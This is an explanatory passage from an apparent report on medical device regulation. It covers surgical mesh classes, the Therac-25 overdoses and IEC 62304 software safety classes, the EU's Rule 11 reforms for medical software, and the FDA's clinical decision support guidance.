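The 2016 order applies only to mesh placed through the vagina for prolapse. Some commenters wanted the FDA to include slings and hernia mesh, but it replied that these were outside the scope of the order. The real reason for the split was the evidence before the 2011 panel. Standard slings had been through good trials with a year of follow-up, and 70% to 80% of operations succeeded, about the same as without mesh. Mesh also wore through the vaginal wall much less often:

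| Use of mesh | Women in whom it wore through | Class since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Prolapse, placed through the vagina | About 10% within a year | III |
| Prolapse, placed through the abdomen | About 4% within two years | II |
| Incontinence sling | About 2% at one year | II |

Most of the lawsuits over vaginal mesh concerned slings, but this is weak evidence that the FDA drew the line in the wrong place, because surgeons implanted far more slings. In 2010 they performed more than 200,000 sling operations and about 100,000 prolapse repairs with mesh. If that year was typical, the FDA received more than twice as many reports per operation about prolapse mesh as about slings. Reports are a crude measure, since many complications go unreported, but here they are consistent with the trials. Heneghan, Aronson and colleagues (2017), severe critics of how regulators handled mesh, call the evidence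 on slings "to some extent reassuring" in *Transvaginal mesh failure*.

The case for Class II was weaker for mini-slings, a newer design that needs only one incision. *Single incision device (TVT Secur) versus retropubic tension-free vaginal tape device (TVT)*, a report on a randomized trial, explains that Ethicon got its mini-sling licensed in 2006 on the evidence for the original TVT. In 2011 the FDA and its panel found inadequate evidence that mini-slings were safe and effective. The FDA still kept them in Class II while manufacturers carried out the studies it had ordered. It did not have the evidence to support that decision until 2024, when it concluded that mini-slings worked as well as standard slings over three years, with similar complications.

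On the evidence, the split was justified for standard slings but a gamble for mini-slings. It also relies on surgeons following the label. A maker that removes prolapse from a mesh's label can still sell the same material for other repairs, and a surgeon can still cut it to shape for prolapse repair. In Japan, where the regulator has not licensed ready-made kits, surgeons who repair prolapse with mesh commonly cut it themselves.

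## Therac-25 and the software safety classes that came after it

Surgical mesh kept its class while surgeons and manufacturers changed its use. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, had the same use as its predecessors, but its maker had moved much of the protection against overdoses from hardware to software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, pieced together the causes from lawsuits and regulators' files. Since 2006, medical software has had its own safety classes, which depend partly on whether anything outside the software would prevent its errors from causing harm.

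### From interlocks to software

A linear accelerator treats cancer with a beam of electrons. Electrons reach only shallow tumours, so for deeper ones the machine fires them at a target to produce X-rays. X-ray mode needs a beam about 100 times as strong, because a cone-shaped filter that evens out the dose also absorbs much of the radiation. A turntable moves the right equipment into place for each mode. If the machine fires the strong beam without the target and filter in place, the patient gets a huge overdose.

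Accelerators traditionally guarded against this with interlocks, mechanical or electrical devices that keep the beam off unless the turntable is in the right position. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, and its French partner CGR kept these interlocks in the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. Both were older CGR designs with a computer added for convenience, and the hardware could work without the computer.

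AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and left out some hardware interlocks, relying on software checks instead. One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program, and AECL also borrowed routines from the Therac-20. The company's March 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors because it assumed testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

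The Therac-25 reached the US market through 510(k), and AECL's earlier accelerators were the obvious predicates. They had the same intended use and had been in service in hospitals for years, but with their interlocks in place.

### Six overdoses

AECL installed eleven Therac-25 machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads, the unit of absorbed radiation used at the time.

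| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would have needed a hip replacement |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Needed surgery and skin grafts; minor disability |
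| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysed; died of the overdose five months later |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died of the overdose three weeks later |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died of related complications in April; already had terminal cancer |

AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton fault. It suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position, modified that part of the machine, and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn that winter, the staff trusted this figure and ruled out the machine as the cause. AECL also told them that it knew of no similar injuries.

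In the autumn of 1985, Canada's radiation regulator and a consultant for the Hamilton clinic both asked for an independent check on the turntable's position. AECL had not installed one when the Tyler accidents happened. The FDA rated the recall that followed the Hamilton accident as Class II. In May 1987, after three deaths, it rated the final recall as Class I, the most serious kind.

### How a quick correction caused an overdose

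At Tyler, the hospital's physicist and the operator managed to reproduce the fault themselves. It worked like this:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, then moved the cursor to the bottom of the screen. The program recorded that she had finished entering data.
2. The program loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
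3. During those eight seconds it should have kept looking for corrections. It looked only while a certain flag was on, however, and a programming error turned the flag off after the first magnet.
4. The operator noticed her mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within the eight seconds.
5. Another part of the program read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. The beam settings stayed on X-rays.
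6. The program never compared the two. The screen showed "beam ready", and when the operator pressed the key, the machine fired the strong beam with no target or filter in its path.

The beam overwhelmed the detectors that measure the dose, so in the first Tyler accident the screen showed an underdose, 6 units out of the 202 prescribed. It also showed the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The operator was used to the machine stopping harmlessly, so she pressed the key to proceed and gave the patient a second overdose as he was getting up from the table.

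The fault occurred only when the operator typed quickly, and the physicist had to practise before he could trigger it at will. AECL's quality manager had cited 2,700 hours of testing, but the figure turned out to be hours of use.

The 1987 overdose at Yakima had a different cause. The program skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter was at zero. It added one to the counter several hundred times while the operator set up a treatment, but the counter could not go above 255, so every 256th step returned it to zero. The operator happened to press the "set" button when the counter was at zero.

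The Tyler fault was also in the Therac-20. At a radiotherapy school in Chicago, new students kept tripping the fuses on a Therac-20, sometimes three times a week, and the school's physicist traced this to the same fault. The machine's protective circuits had kept the beam off each time. The software's years of service had therefore shown that the machine as a whole was safe, but they were much weaker evidence that the software was safe on its own.

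After the second Yakima accident, an FDA official wrote that he was not convinced the software was free of other dangerous faults. The FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine use of the machine. AECL's final repair plan fixed the software and also added a circuit to shut off the beam after one excessive pulse and a separate sensor for the turntable.

### Classes based on the worst harm

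The FDA's Class II rating for radiation therapy machines covers the whole machine and is the same whether a circuit or a program keeps the beam off. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, took a different approach in its standard IEC 62304. Under IEC's *Medical device software* (2006), the maker puts the software itself into a class according to the worst harm a failure could cause:

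| Class | Worst harm | Main duties, as amended in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| A | No injury | Plan the work, write down requirements, test the whole program, control its release |
| B | Injury that is not serious | Also design the program's structure, and check its parts and how they fit together |
| C | Death or serious injury | Also write a detailed design for every unit, and identify which parts must be kept apart for safety |

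A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. Software counts as Class C until its maker classifies it, much as a new type of device starts in Class III in the United States.

In 2006 the IEC told makers to assume a "100 percent" probability of software failure when choosing a class. A software fault is present from the start, rather than developing through wear, and causes trouble when the right conditions arise, as it did when an operator typed quickly. The British standards body BSI explains in its guidance that the probability of such faults is very hard to estimate, so makers should usually judge the risk by the severity of the harm alone. Under the IEC rule, AECL could not have used its estimate of one in 100 billion to justify a lower class.

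Some auditors applied the assumption that software will fail to the whole risk analysis, which would have made most stand-alone medical software unacceptable. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, quotes a participant in the standard's working group who says the assumption was meant only for choosing the safety class. The IEC removed the disputed sentence in 2015, but makers must still assume a failure probability of 1 when they classify software.

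### Credit for safeguards outside the software

The 2006 standard let a hardware safeguard lower the software's class by one step, from C to B or from B to A. IEC's *Medical device software* (2015) amended the standard to remove the one-step limit and to count any safeguard outside the software, including a second, independent program or a procedure that hospital staff follow. If the outside safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable, the software is in Class A, even if a failure could have killed someone without them. Otherwise, it is in Class B or C, depending on how serious the harm could be.

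The Johner Institute points out that this wording is flawed, since makers generally may not sell a device with an unacceptable risk. Its examples of safeguards that can lower the class include a motor that physically cannot turn faster than a safe speed and a second program, running on its own hardware, that checks the first. A monitoring routine inside the same software may make the device safer, but it does not lower the class.

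The amendment also added an easier route for software already on sale. The maker can review past incidents, compare its records with what the standard requires, and decide which missing documents are worth creating. The maker must at least have records of tests on the whole program. As with the hip implants sold before 1976, older products face lighter demands than new ones, but here the maker has to look at how the software has performed.

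### Dividing a program

A large program may have only a few parts that could hurt anyone. The standard lets the maker divide the program and give the parts different classes, so that Class C requirements apply only to the dangerous ones. Each part inherits the program's class unless the maker documents that it is separated from the others well enough to have its own class, for example because the parts run on different processors and share no resources. The program keeps the class of its most dangerous part.

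The Therac-25 shows why the separation matters. Its designers sorted the program's tasks into critical and noncritical ones to decide which should run first, and they classed the task that handled the operator's keyboard as noncritical. But that task shared memory with the tasks that controlled the beam, and the Tyler fault arose from the way they exchanged information. Unless a maker today separated them, the keyboard task would belong in Class C with the beam tasks, even though it seems only to read typing and so might look like Class A.

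### A pump with a flow limiter

A hypothetical infusion pump delivers an opioid painkiller into a vein. The doctor prescribes 2 ml an hour, but the motor can deliver 200. If the software runs the motor at full speed, the patient could stop breathing and die, so the software is in Class C.

The maker then adds a narrow passage to the tubing that limits the flow to 4 ml an hour. Suppose tests show that this rate makes patients drowsy and sick but does not endanger them. If the software stops the pump, the limiter does not help, but the patient would be in pain for a while, which is not a serious injury. The software can therefore move down to Class B.

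| Version of the pump | Worst result of a software failure | Class |
|---|---|---|
| No limiter | Fatal overdose | C |
| Limiter at 4 ml an hour | Drowsiness, or pain if the pump stops | B |
| Limiter, but for a drug that keeps up blood pressure | Death if the pump stops | C |
| Painkiller pump after a redesign removes the limiter | Fatal overdose | C |

In the last row, the maker has removed the limiter so that the pump can deliver fluids faster. The code hasn't changed, but without the limiter a failure could kill a patient, so the software has to go back to Class C before the new version goes on sale. The maker then needs to do the work it skipped, including a detailed design for every software unit. It should also review any known bugs it left in the program because the limiter made them harmless. In the United States, it would also have to decide whether the change needs a new FDA submission.

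This is easy to miss when one team designs the tubing and another writes the software. The standard requires the maker to record the software's class in the device's risk management file. If the maker also notes there that the class depends on the limiter, an engineer who wants to remove the limiter can see what else has to change.

AECL did much the same as the maker of this pump when it reused routines from the Therac-20, which had interlocks, in the Therac-25, which did not. Under the present standard, the interlocks might have justified a lower class for the Therac-20's software, but the same code in the Therac-25 would have been Class C.

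### When the credit is sound, and when it is gaming

Lowering the class is sound engineering if the safeguard would work however badly the software failed. The pump's limiter meets this condition because no command can widen the passage. A valve that the software opens and closes does not, even though it is hardware. *The Therac-25*, Leveson's look back after thirty years, observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

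The safeguard must also cover every failure that could cause serious harm. A limiter prevents an overdose but not an interruption, so it justifies Class B for the painkiller but not for the blood pressure drug. The same conditions apply to the safeguards that AI developers rely on when deciding how to release a model.

Human checks deserve the least credit as safeguards. One therapist who used the Therac-25 reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and the Tyler operator testified that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible. She couldn't see or hear the first Tyler patient's distress because the camera's display was unplugged and the intercom was broken that day. If a maker relies on a human check, the Johner Institute advises it to show that the check works, usually by testing it with users.

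Makers have a financial reason to look for safeguards, because a safeguard can put their software in a lower class, which requires less documentation. This is fine if the safeguard is real. But a maker is gaming the system when it starts from the class it wants and then claims whatever would justify it, such as a line in the manual telling nurses to double-check the flow rate. The maker has then checked its software less carefully without making the patient any safer.

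Lowering software from Class C to Class B because a limiter is present can be sound, but it makes the patient's safety depend more on the limiter. The Johner Institute recommends working to Class C throughout, since professional programmers would write a detailed design and test each unit anyway. That is sensible for a pump, where the work saved by using Class B is small compared with the harm if someone later removes the limiter.

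### From three tiers to two

The FDA has separate tiers for the software documents that makers submit with an application. Its May 2005 guidance had three "levels of concern" (minor, moderate and major). *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) replaced them with two documentation levels, Basic and Enhanced. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the level reflects the risks of the device as a whole, and Basic applies wherever Enhanced does not. Makers therefore benefit less from dividing a program into safer and riskier parts than they do under IEC 62304.

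The change removed the lowest tier. Ketryx, a software company, warned makers that no device software counts as "minor" anymore and advised those with products in that group to review the new requirements closely. The levels affect only what a maker submits. The Johner Institute notes that the FDA still expects the maker to create the full set of documents.

IEC 62304 may lose a tier too. The draft of its second edition essentially replaces Class A with Level I, and Classes B and C with Level II, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). The draft also covers health software that is not a medical device. The pump's software would be in Level II with or without the limiter, so the limiter would no longer reduce the maker's duties. Only a safeguard strong enough to justify Level I would do that, so makers would have less reason to argue over small reductions and more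 reason to claim a large one.

An earlier attempt at a second edition failed. Voting on IEC's *Health software* (2021) ran from January to March 2021, but a European standards catalogue now lists the project as dropped. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* reports that the current draft entered its final stage in May 2026, and expected publication in late 2026 at the earliest. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) still described it as a draft on 22 October, so makers have to keep using Classes A, B and C. Some may be able to keep something like Classes B and C within Level II even after the new edition appears, an option that members of the German standards committee have discussed, according to the Johner Institute.

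## Europe's rule for medical software: from self-declared to reviewed, and partly back

The IEC classes determine how carefully a maker must write and test its software, but not whether anyone outside the company examines the result. In the EU, that depends on the device class. For software, the most important boundary is between Class I, which makers declare themselves, and Class IIa, where review by a notified body begins. Before 2021, much of Europe's medical software was in Class I. A 2017 regulation moved most of it to higher classes, but the EU repeatedly extended the time older products could stay on sale under their old class. In December 2025, when that time still had three years left, the European Commission proposed to rewrite the rule.

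### Why so much software was in Class I

The EU wrote the old rules, Directive 93/42/EEC of 1993, mainly for physical equipment. A 2007 amendment confirmed that stand-alone software with a medical purpose was a device, and classed it as an "active" device, meaning one that runs on electricity or another outside source of energy. Active devices were in Class I, the lowest class, unless they delivered energy to the patient, gave or removed medicines, or directly diagnosed or monitored a vital process such as breathing.

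Software that controlled a machine was in the same class as the machine. A program that only asked questions and displayed an answer was in Class I, because it delivered no energy and measured nothing in the body. That applied even if its answer was that a patient's chest pain did not need urgent care.

### Babylon's symptom checker

A symptom checker is an app that asks people about their symptoms, suggests possible causes, and advises them to call an ambulance, see a doctor or stay at home. The London company Babylon Health offered one of the best known, which it declared a Class I device and registered with Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Registration put the app on a list but did not mean the agency had tested it.

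From 2017, David Watkins, a hospital cancer specialist, tested Babylon's app with invented patients and published cases in which it missed signs of serious illness, including heart attacks. In February 2020, Babylon replied that Watkins had run about 2,400 tests and that its own doctors had found genuine errors in 20 of them. Neither side's figures give a usable error rate, because Watkins was looking for faults and Babylon was judging its own product. A notified body might have missed the same errors, but it would have asked for Babylon's evidence before patients used the app.

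The MHRA could ask for Babylon's technical file, challenge the app's class, investigate incidents, and restrict the app if it proved unsafe or broke the rules. But it could not require an outside review before sale, and no rule set a minimum accuracy for symptom checkers. Incident reports were little help, because someone who stays at home with a heart attack may never connect the outcome with an app. In a December 2020 letter, which TechCrunch reported the following March, the agency told Watkins that it shared his concerns, but the app stayed on sale.

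The EU's stricter rule never applied to the app in Great Britain. By the time the rule took effect, Britain had left the EU and kept rules based on the directive.

### Rule 11, branch by branch

The Johner Institute warns that Rule 11, the 2017 regulation's rule for software, could further undermine Europe's capacity for innovation. The rule has three branches:

| What the software is for | Condition | Class |
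|---|---|---|
| Giving information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment | The decision may cause death or irreversible harm | III |
| | The decision may cause serious harm or lead to surgery | IIb |
| | Any other such decision | IIa |
| Monitoring processes in the body | Changes in a vital sign could mean immediate danger | IIb |
| | Any other process | IIa |
| Anything else | None | I |

The first branch covers most medical software, because most of it is meant to help someone decide on a diagnosis or treatment. As with the IEC classes, the class depends on how bad the harm could be, not how likely it is. Taken literally, the rule would assign Class III to a program that helps a specialist find strokes on a scan, since a wrong decision about a stroke can kill.

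The EU's guidance on the rule is milder. It uses the IMDRF grid to account for how much the output contributes to the decision, so software that only informs a doctor about a critical condition can be in Class IIa. But every category on the grid is Class IIa or higher, even software that gives background information about a minor complaint.

Little medical software is left in Class I. The 2019 guidance gave the example of an app that calculates when a couple is most likely to conceive. An app that uses a similar calculation for contraception is in Class IIb under a separate rule, Rule 15.

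### How much software moved up

The law firm Gleiss Lutz writes that almost no medical software is in Class I under the current rule. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) says the affected products include most apps that help patients manage their own condition. These firms advise manufacturers, who want lighter rules, but the wording of Rule 11 supports their claims. The EU's evaluation also found "unnecessary up-classification" in some cases, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, particularly where software contributed only indirectly to a decision or had little effect on patients.

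Most software that changed class moved into Class IIa or IIb. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from the trade body for medical imaging, radiotherapy and health IT companies, found only three Class III software products in the EU's device database. All three are used to program implanted nerve stimulators, and they are in Class III because the implants are. The database was still incomplete, but the count suggests that regulators and notified bodies have not applied Rule 11's Class III criterion literally.

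### Too few reviewers and three extensions

Moving a product from Class I to Class IIa only works if a notified body has time to review it. The EU had also tightened its requirements for notified bodies, which had to be designated again under the new regulation. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2025), very few had been redesignated when the regulation took effect. By December 2025, 51 bodies were designated. These bodies had to assess existing products as well as new ones, and many manufacturers were not ready. The Commission feared that critical devices would disappear from the market.

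The EU responded by giving manufacturers more time:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| April 2017 | The EU adopts the regulation, to apply from May 2020 |
| December 2019 | A correction lets products that have moved up from Class I stay on sale until May 2024 |
| April 2020 | The EU delays the regulation to May 2021 because of the pandemic |
| March 2023 | The EU extends the deadlines for older products to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class |

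Software that moved up from Class I has until 31 December 2028 to pass an outside review. A symptom checker that its maker declared Class I before May 2021 can therefore stay on sale without that review for more than eleven years after the EU decided it needed one.

The EU's exemption resembles the one for old metal-on-metal hips but is narrower. A new product cannot qualify by claiming to be equivalent to an old one, and an old product loses the exemption if its maker significantly changes its design or intended purpose. The maker also had to apply to a notified body by May 2024. These conditions stop an old declaration from covering an effectively new product, but they also discourage makers from improving their software while they wait for review.

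The Commission calls the extensions a short-term solution that left the underlying problems in place. Its evaluation found that the new rules had made devices safer and the system more transparent, but often at a cost out of proportion to the risk. Small and medium-sized companies make up about 90% of the industry, and the Commission warned that some might withdraw products or launch them late.

### The proposal of December 2025

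On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a long list of changes to the regulation, including a new Rule 11. The text is in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025). Software is in Class I if its output "confers a clinical benefit" and serves a purpose such as diagnosis, treatment or prevention, unless the output is for a disease or condition:

- in a critical situation, with a risk of death or irreversible harm, which puts it in Class III;
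- in a serious situation, with a risk of serious harm or surgery, or "to drive clinical management" in a critical situation, which puts it in Class IIb;
- in a non-serious situation, or to drive management in a serious situation, or to inform management in a critical or serious one, which puts it in Class IIa.

The proposal would also lighten the review. Notified bodies now audit manufacturers every year, but could audit them every two years if earlier audits had gone well and no safety concerns had come up. For Classes IIa and IIb, they would examine the technical file of one representative device and look at others only if they had a reason. Moving from Class I to IIa would then cost a manufacturer less than it does today.

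Moving AI software to Class I could also change its status under the EU AI Act, according to Covington's *European Commission announces long awaited proposal to simplify EU medical device regulations* (2025).

### Would most software return to Class I?

Commentators have read the same text in opposite ways. Gleiss Lutz expects medical software to be in Class I generally and calls this a fundamental change. deGRANDSON, a compliance vendor, makes a similar prediction in the title of its blog post, *Most SaMD to be reclassified as MDR Class 1* (SaMD means software as a medical device). Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* describes Class I as the default unless software informs or drives decisions in serious or critical situations. By contrast, Solicitors Journal, in *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, calls the changes modest and expects almost all medical software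 to stay in at least Class IIa. COCIR concludes that Class I would be impossible.

COCIR argues that the exceptions leave no software in Class I if its output is for a disease or condition, because every situation is critical, serious or non-serious, and the list of exceptions includes all three. The deGRANDSON post does not mention this problem, although its own summary puts non-serious situations in Class IIa.

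But the literal reading would put all software for critical conditions in Class III. The first exception covers critical situations without mentioning what the output does, so it would include software that only informs a doctor. When several parts of the rules apply to a product, the regulation gives it the highest class. The words about driving and informing in critical situations would then have no effect.

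The text makes more sense as an attempt to put the IMDRF grid into a sentence. Nada Alkhayat, a Commission policy officer quoted by Al-Faruque (2026), in *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*, said that the aim was to align the rule with that framework, and called it "very complicated" to express a grid in legal language. On this reading, "in a critical situation" is short for software that treats or diagnoses a critical condition, because the text deals with driving and informing separately. "In a non-serious situation" should then also mean only software that treats or diagnoses. Software that drives or informs decisions about a non-serious condition is not on the list, so it stays in Class I:

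| What the output does | Critical | Serious | Non-serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | III | IIb | IIa |
| Drives clinical management | IIb | IIa | I, or IIa if read literally |
| Informs clinical management | IIa | IIa | I, or IIa if read literally |

One good argument against this reading is that the drafters may simply have copied the grid from the EU's existing guidance into the law. That grid has IIa in all three non-serious boxes, and the rest of it matches the proposal exactly. But if they copied it, almost no software would qualify for the Class I offered at the start of the rule, and the Commission says it wants to avoid high classes for software that has little effect on patients.

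The grid reading is therefore the better one, but it does not support the prediction that most software would return to Class I. Only two of the nine boxes could be Class I. COCIR's examples of software for non-serious situations include programs that predict migraines or help manage cholesterol. If there are many such products, Class I could become large again, but software for cancer, sepsis or heart attacks would stay in Class IIa or above on either reading. A notified body that followed the existing guidance could also keep the two disputed boxes in Class IIa until a court or new guidance settled the question.

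### COCIR's objections

COCIR wants a larger Class I but objects to the Commission's wording, mainly the terms "inform" and "drive". The IMDRF's definitions of the two overlap. Software that helps with a diagnosis "drives" management, while software that sets out the options for diagnosis only "informs" it. COCIR says this has hardly mattered under the current rule, because a notified body usually has to review the product either way. Under the proposal, the choice of term could determine whether anyone outside the company reviews the product.

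Because the class depends on the intended purpose, which the maker states, a company could also describe its product as "informing" doctors and get a lower class than a competitor whose software does the same thing. The same weakness let manufacturers keep riskier uses off their stents' labels. COCIR's objection is more credible because its own members might benefit from such wording.

The phrase "risk of causing" is also unclear, because the proposal does not specify whether the risk comes from the output, the disease, the situation or what people do afterwards. If remote possibilities count, almost any program could end up in a high class.

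COCIR would replace the choice between informing and driving with a test of whether a health professional oversees the output:

| | Critical | Serious | Non-serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| No professional oversight | III | IIb | I |
| Professional oversight | IIa | IIa | I |

An auditor can check whether a doctor sees a result before anyone acts on it, and whether the doctor can reject it. That is easier to establish than whether a sentence informs or drives. But COCIR also accepts a looser arrangement, in which the doctor monitors the software's performance over time, for example on a dashboard, instead of confirming each result. A dashboard may show that an app has become less accurate, but it won't stop a patient with a stroke from receiving advice to go to bed. COCIR would still move such an app from Class III to Class IIa. The Therac-25 operators were present for every treatment and still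 provided little protection, so a two-class reduction is generous when the doctor sees only averages.

The test would also suit COCIR's members, many of whose products help hospital staff read scans. Software for detecting strokes or colon cancer would be in Class IIa as long as a professional oversaw it. Apps that people use without a professional's oversight would be in the higher classes.

COCIR offers a second version without Class III, which would put software for critical or serious conditions in Class IIb if it is used without oversight and in Class IIa if it is used with oversight. It argues that Class III normally requires a clinical investigation, while a study of past scans may provide better evidence about diagnostic software. It also points out that a physical device for diagnosing melanoma would only be in Class IIb. These are reasonable arguments about what evidence to require,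 but they do not show that an unsupervised app for detecting strokes is less dangerous than the Commission thinks.

### One symptom checker under four rules

Suppose a company sells a symptom checker to the public. It accepts any symptom, including chest pain, and advises the user what to do next. The company also considers three variations. The first uses the same code, but its stated purpose is only to inform users about possible causes. In the second, a nurse checks every answer before the user sees it. The third is for minor complaints such as colds and hay fever.

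| Version | 1993 directive | Current Rule 11, with EU guidance | Commission's proposal | COCIR's main wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any symptom, advises the user | I | IIb or III | IIb or III | III |
| Same code, described as informing | I | IIa | IIa | III |
| Any symptom, nurse checks each answer | I | IIb | IIb | IIa |
| Minor complaints only | I | IIa | I or IIa | I |

The first version could fall into either of two classes. Sorting patients by urgency counts as driving management, but the app comes close to diagnosis when a user acts on its advice at once, with no doctor involved. In the second row, the company lowers the class under both the current rule and the proposal by changing only how it describes the app. A regulator could reject that description if the app still told people to call an ambulance. COCIR's wording closes this loophole and is stricter than the Commission's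 for an app that people use alone.

The last row depends on who uses the app. Someone having a heart attack may mistake it for indigestion and open an app for minor complaints. The company can make the app safer by having it ask about warning signs, but an app that looks for signs of a heart attack is arguably no longer only for minor complaints. A rule based on stated purpose could therefore give the company a reason to leave out those questions.

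### Parliament and Council

Both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must agree to the proposal. Parliament's public health committee has adopted a position that keeps most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December.

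Health ministers approved the Council's position on 8 December 2026, as Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026) reported. The same day, the German inspection association TÜV-Verband warned in *Medizinprodukte* that the ministers' version would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. It proposed lighter and cheaper reviews for manufacturers with a proven record of quality, instead of lower requirements for everyone. TÜV companies earn money from these reviews as notified bodies, so they have an interest in the outcome, as COCIR's members do.

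Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a single text. Until they do, makers of older Class I software must prepare for a review, due by the end of 2028, that the new rule might make unnecessary.

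## Software kept outside the device classes: decision support, wellness products and chatbots

The dispute over Rule 11 is about which medical software needs an outside review. In the United States, some health software has no class because it is not legally a device. Its maker does not have to register with the FDA or report injuries, which even the maker of a Class I device normally has to do.

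Software can stay outside the device classes in two ways. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA also uses "enforcement discretion" for some other products, which may well be devices but to which the agency does not intend to apply the rules. Whether a product qualifies for either treatment depends a lot on how its maker words its purpose.

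### Four conditions for decision support

Clinical decision support is software that helps people make medical decisions, such as a program that warns a doctor when two drugs interact. Under the Cures Act, it is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
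3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

Software that advises patients fails the third condition, however simple it is.

The FDA has changed its view of how much the third condition allows. Its 2019 draft guidance would have exempted several types of software that the final version did not, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*. The final version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), counted a list of treatment options as a recommendation but excluded single specific answers, risk scores for a particular disease, and anything meant for an urgent decision. The FDA's reason was automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's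 suggestion. It thought doctors were more likely to be uncritical of a single answer than of a list, especially when short of time.

Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added limits with little basis in the statute and was holding back useful software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). They had a point about the third condition, which doesn't mention urgency or the number of options. But the fourth requires that a doctor be able to review the software's reasoning, which a doctor has no time to do when a patient is going into shock.

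The FDA's revised guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), largely follows this logic. It moves the main discussion of urgency to the fourth condition. Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third, but the FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency also dropped its blanket statement about risk scores. Its 2022 list of devices included a program that picked a specific chemotherapy drug from a patient's diagnosis and biopsy. The 2026 list of exempt software includes a program that tells the doctor a patient is in the group for which a chemotherapy drug is approved.

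Congress had not changed the law in between. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the FDA did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes this large.

### One sepsis tool under both readings

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection, and each hour of delay in treatment can reduce survival by 8%, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. Suppose a hospital program takes a patient's age, laboratory results and routine temperature readings from the medical record, calculates the chance of sepsis, and alerts a nurse if the chance is high.

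The program passes the first two conditions under both versions of the guidance. (If it also analysed hourly pulse readings, the FDA would treat those as a pattern, and it would fail the first.) In 2022 it failed the third condition because it produced a risk score and an urgent alarm. In 2026 it still fails, and the FDA names sepsis alarms as an example of software that remains a device. The revision matters more for less urgent versions of the program:

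| What the program does | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a nurse to possible sepsis | Device | Device |
| Shows the risk of sepsis in the next 24 hours, without an alarm | Device | Probably a device |
| Estimates the risk of sepsis in the 90 days after an operation | Device | Probably no enforcement, if the doctor can review the basis |
| Shows a doctor reference information about sepsis | Exempt | Exempt |

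The two entries marked "probably" are based on the FDA's examples for other conditions. The agency would not enforce the rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems, but it would enforce them against one that predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours.

More than half of American hospitals use a sepsis tool from the records company Epic Systems, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested it, only 12% of the patients it flagged went on to have sepsis during their stay. Staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case, as Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports. That might be acceptable for a disease this dangerous, if the checks are quick. But the tool's accuracy varies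 between hospitals, so a hospital cannot assume the tool will work as well there as it did elsewhere.

The 2022 guidance classified such alarms as devices. But as of 2024, there was no public record of the FDA acting against a hospital for using one without clearance, or of a hospital switching one off to comply.

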